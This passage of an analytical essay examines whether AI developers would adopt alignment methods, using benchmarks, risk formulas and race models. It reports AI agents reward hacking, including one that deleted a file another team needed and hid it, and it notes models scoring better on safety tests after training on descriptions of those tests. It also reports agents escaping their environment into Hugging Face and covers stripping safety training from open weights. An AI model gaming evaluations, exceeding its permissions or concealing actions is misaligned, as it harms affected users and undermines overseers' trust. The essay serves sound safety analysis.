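If outsiders can't tell whether a developer has adopted an alignment method, the developer can take credit for adopting it without doing the work it requires. Even an installed safeguard may not be in use. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force had for years set the codes locking its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this, and nobody outside it could have checked at the time.

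Independent testers can already learn something about how AI models behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for harmful capabilities, covers 78 model releases. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the testers put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

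This is close to a direct measurement of the gap in adoption, because an agent that cheats is not pursuing what its developers intended. It can't show which training methods the developers used, but for safety that matters less than the result. Karnofsky suggests that a monitoring body could require every system above a given capability to do as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best available methods. Developers could then keep their procedures secret and use any cheaper method that achieved the same result.

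Such a rule is only as good as the tests it relies on. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that no finite set of observations can generally certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of situations. A more practical worry is that a model's knowledge of testing may improve its score. In one experiment, models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after researchers trained them on texts describing how safety evaluations work. A developer that wanted to avoid the tax could raise its models' scores this way on purpose, and others might do so by accident because their training data includes descriptions of the tests.

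Outside testers also see only the models that a company lets them use. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtains truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers pay their outside testers, and others disclose little about the testers' independence or freedom to publish. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to its internal use of a model, and it acknowledged that outsiders finished testing only after broad internal use had begun. This delay is particularly serious for automated research, because the world's most capable AI researcher could work inside one company for months before any outsider sees it.

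Governments are starting to demand more access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor inside a company could see training runs and internal systems that public benchmarks don't cover. Three serious proposals in Congress would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. But these are American measures, and American auditors can't inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris without that country's consent.

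### After the weights are public

Even if a developer completes the first four steps, once it publishes its model's weights, anyone who has them can fine-tune the model (train it further) and remove its safe behaviour. When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can keep its filters running and refuse dangerous jobs, but it can't do either with a downloaded copy, and it can't recall one.

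DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all publish the weights of their most advanced models. According to the index, none of those releases had safeguards against this kind of tampering. The three are also among the four companies in the index that have not published a safety framework, a document explaining what a company will do about severe risks.

| Developer | Overall grade | Existential safety grade | Published safety framework | Publishes its frontier weights |
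|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes | No |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D- | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No | No |
| xAI | F | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | Yes |
| Mistral | F | F | No | Yes |

These grades, all from the Future of Life Institute, reflect company policies as well as model behaviour, and the two don't always match. On MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 15.8, compared with 17.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 53.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (lower is better). Z.ai evidently produced a fairly honest model despite its poor grade. But it publishes the model's weights, so people who download them can remove that honesty.

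Großmann cites a 2026 study which found that removing the safety training of open-weight models was easier than increasing their underlying biological capabilities. This supports Moonshot's approach of leaving out hacking knowledge, since anyone who wants to restore it has to find the material and teach it to the model. But leaving out knowledge can't produce alignment in general, because a system capable enough to be useful will have many abilities it could misuse, and developers can't remove them all.

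Better alignment might even make deliberate misalignment easier. A 2025 paper that Großmann discusses argues that a model which separates good behaviour from bad more sharply also gives an adversary a clearer distinction to reverse. If so, publishing a well-aligned model would also give others the means to make a misaligned one. This would greatly help anyone who wanted a dangerous system, though it would not matter for a developer trying in good faith to build a safe one.

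Open models are close behind the frontier. Mozilla estimated the gap at about four and a half months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and Raschka put it at about three months for the best open model. Both figures are averages or snapshots based on released models, and leading companies hold some systems back, so the true gap is probably longer. Three months is also the shortest lead that Yudkowsky considered for a project performing a pivotal act. If the gap stays this short until AI becomes dangerous, the discoverer of an alignment method would have a few months to get it adopted before anyone could download a comparable system and remove any alignment it had.

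### A series of methods

Karnofsky avoids speaking of "the" alignment problem and expects a series of them. A developer may learn how to align its current systems and then use them to help align more powerful ones, which will fail in new ways. The steps described so far for a single method would have to be repeated for each solution, at every other developer.

Großmann goes further and argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all. Alignment, Großmann claims, has no well-defined target, nobody could guarantee it even with a fixed target, and aligned systems could still harm society. Großmann also criticises MIRI for calling for a halt to AI development until the problem "has been solved", because this treats alignment as something researchers can finish.

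Aligning AI with human values is difficult because those values conflict and change, and AI can change them. If millions of people talk to AI systems every day, those conversations may gradually alter what they consider acceptable, and developers would be trying to match values that their own products had changed. This is less of a problem when alignment means doing what the developers intend, since a company can at least write down its intentions. But written intentions don't cover situations that nobody foresaw, and a company's intentions change too.

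Großmann bases the claim about guarantees on results from computer science. Checking even simple properties of some common neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. No procedure can decide every such question for sufficiently general programs. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that developers may solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. Engineers also depend on many systems that nobody has proved safe in every case.

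Großmann argues against settling for approximate alignment because rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a hundred million times a day, it will fail a hundred times every day. This is a strong argument against calling such a system safe in general, but a weaker argument that it would cause a catastrophe, because most isolated failures would do limited damage and developers could learn from them. The argument about catastrophe is also strong if a failing system can copy itself to other machines, or if its failure can spread through a group of cooperating systems.

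The third claim is about groups of AI systems. Großmann describes an experiment in which researchers compared single systems with organisations of many agents, all built from models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind has shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned to begin with, so the problem may come partly from the agents themselves and not from combining them. Still, a developer that adopts a method for single models can't assume that it also works for a thousand of them cooperating. The developer may need another method for groups, with its own alignment tax and tests.

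If Karnofsky or Großmann is right, a developer will have to adopt alignment methods more than once. With the same invented odds as before, a competitor with a 59% chance of adopting the method for one generation of models has only about a one-in-five chance of doing so for three in a row. That estimate is too low for a company that has already hired the staff, admitted the auditors and accepted the cost, since the next round should be easier. It could be too high if each new method costs more than the last.

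There is little evidence that adoption, once begun, continues by itself. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, four got a lower grade the second time and only Meta got a higher one. Models from the same company can also differ sharply. Gray Swan caught Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheating in 8.0% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two models may differ in size and purpose, so this doesn't prove that Google adopted a better method between them. But a customer, regulator or rival who tested only one model and assumed the other cheated about as often would have been badly wrong.

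## How much risk remains when adoption is partial

A short formula roughly estimates the risk that remains when most, but not all, developers adopt a working alignment method. Nobody can yet estimate its inputs well, so it is mainly useful for comparing cases, such as adoption by eight of ten developers with adoption by all ten. Adoption can also change how fast developers move and what they are willing to deploy, so total risk may fall by less than the formula suggests, or even rise.

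### Counting the holdouts

Suppose *a* developers adopt the method, and each then has a chance *h* of causing a catastrophe in any given year. Another *m* developers are holdouts, each with a higher yearly chance *k*. One adopter gets through a year safely with probability 1 − *h*, so all of them get through *T* years safely with probability (1 − *h*)^(*aT*). The same reasoning gives (1 − *k*)^(*mT*) for the holdouts. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

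1 − (1 − *h*)^(*aT*) × (1 − *k*)^(*mT*).

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the alignment method cuts this to 0.1% for those who adopt it.

| Who adopts | Chance of at least one catastrophe in five years |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 64% |
| Eight of ten | 21% |
| Nine of ten | 14% |
| All ten | 5% |
| Eight of ten, and defences contain 90% of the holdouts' failures | 6% |

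With eight adopters, most of the remaining risk comes from the other two developers. Perfecting the method would still leave a risk of about 18%, while persuading one of the two holdouts to use the existing method would lower the risk to 14%. Once a method is this good, getting another developer to use it reduces risk more than improving it further.

Eight adopters out of ten may be an optimistic assumption. In the earlier five-step example, a competitor had a 59% chance of adopting the method. If the discoverer uses its own method and each of nine competitors has that same chance of adopting it, the five-year risk is about 33%.

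In the last row of the table, if good defences stop nine out of ten failures from becoming catastrophes, each holdout's effective risk drops from 2% a year to 0.2%, which is almost as good as full adoption. Whether defences could do this depends largely on the offence–defence balance.

The risk also grows with time. With eight of the ten developers adopting and no defences, it reaches 62% after twenty years, nearly as high as after five years with no adopters. Even when all ten adopt, it reaches 18%. Partial adoption slows the build-up of risk, but somebody still has to end the acute risk period.

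### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but adopters who all use the same method might share a hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method doesn't work at all, in which case each adopter's risk is still 2% a year without their knowing it. The five-year risk then rises from 5% to about 11% with full adoption, and from 21% to about 26% with eight adopters.

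Shared failures can also lower the total risk. If the two holdouts run copies of the same model and would always fail together, they add a 10% risk over five years instead of 18%, because two simultaneous catastrophes count as one. The effect on total risk depends on whether a common cause makes each developer more dangerous than people thought or only makes their failures coincide.

The formula also uses a fixed number of holdouts. If two more appear every year, perhaps by modifying published models, there will be ten of them by the fifth year and the total risk will be about 48%.

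The formula also assigns all holdouts the same risk from the start, as if they were equally capable. If holdouts needed two years to reach dangerous capability, the total risk would fall from 21% to about 15%. But a holdout avoids the alignment tax, so it may be ahead of the adopters, and its systems could then be more dangerous than the adopters' ever were.

Finally, *h* and *k* stay the same whatever the developers do. This is the least realistic assumption, because a developer with a safer system may use it more boldly, and its competitors may react.

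### The dangerous valley

A method that makes a system safer can do harm if it leads the developer to deploy a system that would otherwise have been held back. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley problem. A self-interested developer won't deploy a very badly aligned system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. A very well aligned system is mostly safe to deploy. Between these extremes, the risk can be low enough for the developer to accept but still too high for everybody else, who would bear most of the damage.

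They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the developer gains 10 from deploying its system and loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. Its expected gain exceeds its expected loss if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Society gains 20 and loses 10,000 in a catastrophe, so deployment is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 0.2%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result | What the developer does |
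|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5 | −1,480 if deployed | Holds the system back |
| 5% | +5 | −480 | Deploys |
| 0.1% | +9.9 | +10 | Deploys |

A method that cuts the system's risk from 15% to 5% triggers its deployment, which causes an average loss to society of 480. Without the method, the system would have stayed in the laboratory and caused no loss. A method that cut the risk to 0.1% would have benefited everyone.

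This depends on the developer holding back at the original 15% risk. Suppose a competitor is about to release a similar system, and the developer would lose 10 by staying out of the market. It would then deploy at any risk below 20%, including 15%, so cutting the risk to 5% saves society 1,000. The valley is therefore a problem mainly among cautious developers. Reckless or hard-pressed developers already deploy at the higher risk, so even a partial safety gain helps.

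Guest and colleagues point out that developers can also enter the valley by misjudging the risk. A company can make the same mistake when deciding whether to begin or continue a training run, because a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous before anyone deploys it. Regulators and the public can make it too, if they relax their opposition too early.

They propose a licensing system in which a regulator can block a deployment that the developer wants. They also propose limiting how many organisations can deploy such systems, by controlling large computing clusters and protecting model weights from theft. A windfall clause, which they also mention, would have developers give away profits above a very high threshold. In the invented example, the clause would have to take 98% of the developer's gain to lower the developer's limit from 10% to society's 0.2%, so it could hardly work alone.

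Partial success can also make people feel too safe. A method might make a system look aligned when it isn't, or fix today's systems without working on tomorrow's. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, less blatantly misaligned. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the chatbot did little damage and made many more people aware of the problem. A polished version might have reassured them about future systems on which the same techniques would fail.

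They expect people to be able to manage these problems well enough for alignment work to be highly beneficial overall.

### Spending safety on speed

Developers might also respond to a safety gain by moving faster. Economists and political scientists study this with models of races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a well-known 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which each firm chooses how safe to be, and more safety means slower progress. Firms cut safety to improve their chances of winning, which encourages competitors to do the same.

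Later models account for the technology itself becoming safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well as itself. Both states gain knowledge over time, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

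In one of their numerical examples, the two states are only moderately hostile and one is ahead. If an attempt with the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always use it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both choose the weaker version. If researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%, both states start using it immediately, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster.

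If the risk had started at 16%, reducing it further would have made the race safer, because the states would already have been using the powerful version. Reducing risk also makes a race between bitter enemies safer over a wider range of starting risks, since they are willing to use dangerous technology anyway. A safety gain is most likely to backfire when competitors are holding back because of the danger and the gain is large enough to end their caution but too small to make the technology safe.

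This finding complicates a company's decision about which safety results to share. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until these can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on making the less powerful version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it. But if competitors are already deploying dangerous systems, a company that waits is withholding safety results they could have used.

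A holdout that has fallen behind may be especially dangerous. In the same model, a state that is behind and deeply hostile to the leader, but still has a chance of winning, will gamble on technology it doesn't fully understand. The risk falls if it catches up, because it can then compete more safely. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up. Sharing knowledge with a competitor can therefore reduce the risk in some cases, and a leader can also offer it in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find conditions in which a leader shares some discoveries and the other state agrees not to race.

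These thresholds depend on the chosen parameters, so the 17% figure isn't a general fact about AI. The paper also considers only the least dangerous stable outcome in each case, and real competitors might end up in a more dangerous one.

### Lower danger and faster safety research

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, distinguish two kinds of safety progress that have opposite effects. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, below 1. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capabilities exceed what safety knowledge can handle. If either firm's do, both firms risk a catastrophe that would end all their profits.

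The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means staying level with safety knowledge. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its competitor's at a rate β. In the simplest version, the hazard λ (the rate at which catastrophe strikes) is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. The result then depends on two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
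- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

The paper's illustrations use α = 2 and β = 1. If safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5), the hazard cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1.2, firms that start level with safety knowledge can pace forever at no risk. If a new method makes going too fast less deadly and cuts the hazard to 0.4, pacing breaks down. The firms then race without ever stopping, so a catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run. If safety research also speeds up, raising *g* to 0.9, the cut-offs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.4 is high enough to make pacing stable.

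So a safety gain that makes recklessness less harmful encourages firms to race, while one that lets safety keep up with faster development gives them less reason to outpace it. Automated alignment research could raise *g*, but only if it speeds up safety more than capabilities, because *g* is relative to the firms' top speed.

Pacing is also fragile in this model. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can develop a model internally for a long time can build a large lead before its competitor sees the model and responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing continues only if the delay before the competitor sees the model is short enough.

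In the model, both firms benefit equally from safety knowledge, as if adoption were automatic. The model therefore shows that a race can continue even without holdouts, but it doesn't show how a firm would behave if its competitor had the knowledge and refused to use it.

### A safety gain that developers partly give back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder effect. In its model, three laboratories race through a takeoff period that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. In the basic scenario, they all choose 50%, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

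Gan then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But better safety research leaves less risk for an extra month of delay to remove, so each laboratory has less reason to wait. The laboratories raise the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. With larger improvements in safety research, their reaction also cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, though total risk still falls in every case.

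Requiring more safety work has a similar result. If every laboratory must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, each puts the rest into capabilities, and the risk drops from 75% to about 54%. A binding common limit on capability research would reduce the risk much more, to 6%, even with the safety share left at 5%.

One part of the model resembles partial adoption, though of restraint rather than an alignment method. If one laboratory slows to the speed that would be best for all three together, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring.

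These percentages describe a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, which are too low for the model to reproduce the race it assumes. The direction of the result is more useful than its size, but even the direction depends on laboratories being able to adjust their speed gradually. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states choose between a few versions of a technology, so a small change in safety can cause a large jump in behaviour.

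In both cases, as a rough rule, a safety method reduces total risk unless developers increase their exposure by a larger factor than the method reduces the danger. In the invented example, the method cut an adopter's risk from 2% to 0.1%, so a developer would have to increase its exposure twentyfold to cancel the gain. If the method only halved the risk, doubling the pace of development would be enough.

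Total risk also depends on how the holdouts react. Suppose the eight adopters use their new method to move faster, and the two holdouts cut corners to keep up, raising their yearly risk from 2% to 3%. The total risk over five years is then 29% instead of 21%, even though the method works as intended for everyone who uses it.

### How people behave in a race

There is little direct evidence on whether people really react this way. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported on a game they had run online, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as competing technology companies.

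In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

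At the 90% level, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each over an average race of nine rounds. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect only about 7 each, because they lose everything nine times out of ten. A player who stays Safe against an Unsafe opponent can expect even less, about 5. Both players would do far better if both chose Safe, but neither gains by switching to Safe alone.

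The data did not support the researchers' main preregistered predictions. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. The first result is also evidence against a simple version of the models above, since people were not noticeably bolder when the technology was safer.

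The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, behaved differently from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to a caption, these players chose Unsafe less often, while the regression results and the discussion suggest they chose it more often. If they chose it more often, a large enough safety gain did make people bolder.

The clearest pattern in how each race developed was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks in some of the analyses, but this depended on what both players had done in the previous round, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. All these findings came from exploratory analyses, where patterns are more likely to appear by chance.

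The experiment has serious gaps as evidence about AI companies. Every player always had a competitor, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Real companies have boards, regulators, reputations and years to make decisions, and they can talk to each other. The players' response to an opponent's last move is still worth taking seriously, because if companies respond the same way, a few holdouts could make adopters less careful too.

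### The same game with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had AI systems play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They compared 420 sequences of play from seven language models, 60 from each, with the 340 from people.

People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model tended to play in a few similar ways, while people varied much more. The researchers sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns. Human games appeared in all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

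Changing a short description of the company's executive from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking one raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies ever let AI systems advise them on how fast to go, the advice could depend heavily on the wording of the instructions.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which remembered the rules 97% of the time but worked out how the race had changed after a move only 22% of the time. In other tests, its choices shifted when the researchers told the same game as a different story or replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with letters. The seven models may have understood more, but the study doesn't establish that. Its results are some evidence of how these models respond to a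 particular prompt, but very little evidence of what the people who run AI companies would do with a safer system and a competitor close behind.

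## The argument that automated research postpones the coordination problem

If most of the remaining danger comes from developers that don't use an alignment method, improving the method further leaves most of the danger in place. Critics have turned this into an argument against relying on automated alignment research. The plan seems to offer a way around the political work of getting competitors to agree, and the critics say it only puts that work off. Their argument runs as follows:

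1. Alignment research produces knowledge of how to build aligned AI.
2. That knowledge makes a system safer only if the people who build the system use it.
3. One developer that is able to build dangerous AI and doesn't use the knowledge can be enough to cause a global catastrophe.
4. Nothing in the research plan makes such a developer adopt the method or stop building.
5. The plan therefore still needs the coordination that it seemed to make unnecessary.

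Almost nobody disputes that research produces knowledge, or that someone has to use that knowledge before it protects anyone. People disagree about how dangerous a single holdout is and about what counts as part of the research plan.

The word "can" in the premise covers a wide range of probabilities. If one misaligned superintelligence could overpower a world full of aligned systems, a single holdout would make disaster very likely. If the aligned systems could usually contain it, the premise would still be true but much less alarming. In the invented example of ten developers, two of them holdouts, good defences cut the five-year risk from 21% to 6%.

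The conclusion also goes slightly further than the premises, which show only that the plan needs something besides research to deal with holdouts. That could be an agreement, a pivotal act that stops them by force, or a defence that makes their systems harmless. The case for coordination in particular is strongest for people who reject pivotal acts and doubt that such defences would work.

Plans for automated research differ in whether they address holdouts. OpenAI's four-year goal, set in 2023, covered only the core technical challenges, so the premise that the plan does nothing about holdouts is true of that goal almost by definition. Other defenders of automated research have broader plans in mind.

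### Whose safety margin counts

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, has made one of the most detailed cases for automating alignment research. In his simplified model, every developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its range. Three "security factors" help it do this. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates the frontier and the range, and capability restraint delays more powerful AI until the range covers it.

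Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, and risk evaluation is a torch. Capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have melted the slime in front of them, which they need even with a better lamp.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to this model in a comment on Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*. He pointed out that developers have different frontiers and different safety ranges, so "safety progress" doesn't specify whose safety is progressing. Humanity's survival depends on every developer's margin between the two. He also doubted that a single company's safety range is well defined. The most powerful AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far more powerful than any it would deploy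 safely in practice, because large organisations coordinate badly even internally.

Some invented numbers make the objection concrete. On a capability scale from 0 to 100, the discoverer's best AI is at 60 and could safely go up to 80, a margin of 20. A competitor's best AI is at 55, but without the method it is safe only up to 40, so its margin is −15. If more research raises the discoverer's limit to 100, the discoverer's margin doubles to 40 and the competitor's stays at −15. A catastrophe at either company would hurt everybody, so the lowest margin matters most, and the research hasn't changed it.

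Carlsmith replied that he had already made the point about multiple actors. In the essay that introduced the model, he wrote that one cautious developer isn't enough if another is careless, that each may take greater risks for fear of the other gaining power or market share, and that more developers make this worse. He also defined the three factors for civilisation as a whole, as whatever ultimately determines each developer's safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint.

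So Carlsmith and Wentworth agree about the facts. They mostly dispute whether the model makes those facts prominent enough. Under Carlsmith's definition, though, safety progress includes every developer's ability to build safely, so the research plan has to do more than produce a breakthrough inside one laboratory.

### When the discoverer doesn't use its own method

The holdout in this argument is usually another company, but it could be the one that made the discovery. Michael Dickens (2026) wrote *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* in response to Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at Anthropic. Hubinger had written that if developers only have to train away easily detectable behavioural problems, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine was, and he does not expect them to fail.

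Dickens imagines a leading developer that knows how to build and align superintelligence but needs time to do the alignment work. It rushes ahead without doing this relatively easy work because it fears that a competitor will get there first or because its chief executive wants more power. A sufficiently careful developer wouldn't do this, but Dickens thinks none of the leading companies has credibly shown that it would do the right thing. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at 10% even if alignment is easy and today's methods carry over to superintelligence, but calls that figure off-the-cuff.

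Much of the essay is about a different danger, in which methods that worked on weaker systems fail on a superintelligence. That would be a failure of the research, while the rushed launch would be a failure to apply it. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769 had a similar problem. It had no brakes, because earlier steam machines hadn't needed any, and Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall.

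Readers objected that a list of ways to fail doesn't show that failure is likely. One also thought the steam-engine comparison was about the total effort alignment would take. Dickens's point about competition still holds on this reading, since a company in a hurry can skip even a small job, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

In an online discussion of OpenAI's Superalignment plan, one participant argued that even if OpenAI could use its AI to solve alignment in two years, this would not matter if it used the same AI to build a misaligned superintelligence in eighteen months. Another participant considered a two-year delay a substantial but not extreme sacrifice, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance that people would accept sacrifices of that size to avoid an existential catastrophe.

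The company may not need to wait that long. Suppose progress depends only on the amount of AI labour, and the company gives 5% of its labour to alignment and 95% to capabilities. Alignment then takes 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 years of the company's full labour, and superintelligence takes 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425 years. By raising alignment's share to 6.6%, the company could finish both in 1.525 years, delaying superintelligence by about nine days. If it had split its labour evenly at the start, the delay would be three months. But if each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before, extra labour doesn't help, and the company has to delay superintelligence by the full six months.

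If labour is the bottleneck, the company in the example fails mainly because of its own priorities, which it could change without giving up much. But if time is the bottleneck, it needs six months in which no competitor overtakes it, and it may not be able to secure that time alone.

*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* (Dickens, 2025) points out that AI companies already employ many human researchers, and that most of them work on capabilities. Dickens expects companies to divide their AI researchers in the same way. Dickens also expects the second-placed company to be at most a few months behind, so the leader will keep saying that it can't switch to safety yet. A reader replied that devoting a constant 5% to alignment might be enough, because the AI systems doing alignment research would improve along with the systems they had to align.

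OpenAI's behaviour so far supports both sides. Its Superalignment team reportedly never got close to the share of computing power it was promised. But in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A visible accident can evidently outweigh a lab's fear of falling behind, at least for a while, but a misaligned system that hid its intentions would give no such warning.

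### Research as one of three needs

Carlsmith can reply to the critics that he never claimed research would be enough. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that AI researchers will need enough time too, even if they take over nearly all of the alignment work from people. He values automation because it shortens the restraint that is still needed. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so a plan that relied on them might need a pause lasting decades.

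Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by a single developer from restraint by several together. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead by slowing down and spending the time on safety, but the lead may be short, especially if everyone has been racing to get one. A developer can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for the others, but those who keep racing still pose the original danger. He therefore concludes that collective restraint is also necessary, through regulation within countries and some form of coordination between them.

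This is a good defence against the charge that advocates have overlooked the other developers. But advocates who use it accept the critics' conclusion, and the critics can answer that listing three needs doesn't meet all three. In 2023 OpenAI promised resources for the research, but said only that governance would need new institutions. Carlsmith himself is "fairly pessimistic" in absolute terms even about domestic regulation, which he considers easier than international agreement.

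AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that vast numbers of AIs do alignment research during the delay, after people have built systems to monitor them and trained them to be honest. The scenario treats alignment as probably solvable, but not in three months. It shows that one plan can include both automated research and an agreed slowdown, but it is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so it isn't evidence that governments would agree to the plan.

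### Other plans also leave problems for later

Other plans besides automated research also stop before the danger is over. After a pivotal act that melts the world's GPUs, somebody would still have to keep people from making new ones and work out alignment. Carlsmith treats a global pause, an automated alignment researcher and technology for copying human brains into computers as "waystations", intermediate goals from which people still need a route to safety. A pivotal act belongs on the same list, because a developer first obtains a powerful AI and then has to save the world with it. Rejecting every plan that leaves later problems to others would rule out nearly all of them.

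Critics can answer that it matters which problem a plan leaves unsolved and how much time remains to solve it. A pause or a successful pivotal act removes the immediate deadline for solving alignment, while a research breakthrough leaves both the holdouts and the deadline in place. Carlsmith's standard supports this answer, since he thinks a good waystation should make it clear why the rest of the path becomes much easier. An automated researcher meets that standard if the developer has time to use it and the others are willing to adopt its findings.

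The pause is the better option only if it lasts. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but he has serious doubts that it could do so for decades. If nobody learns how to align AI during a three-year pause, the danger afterwards will be the same as before, and more developers may be able to cause it. Automated research may be the best use of a short pause.

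### How many developers have to agree

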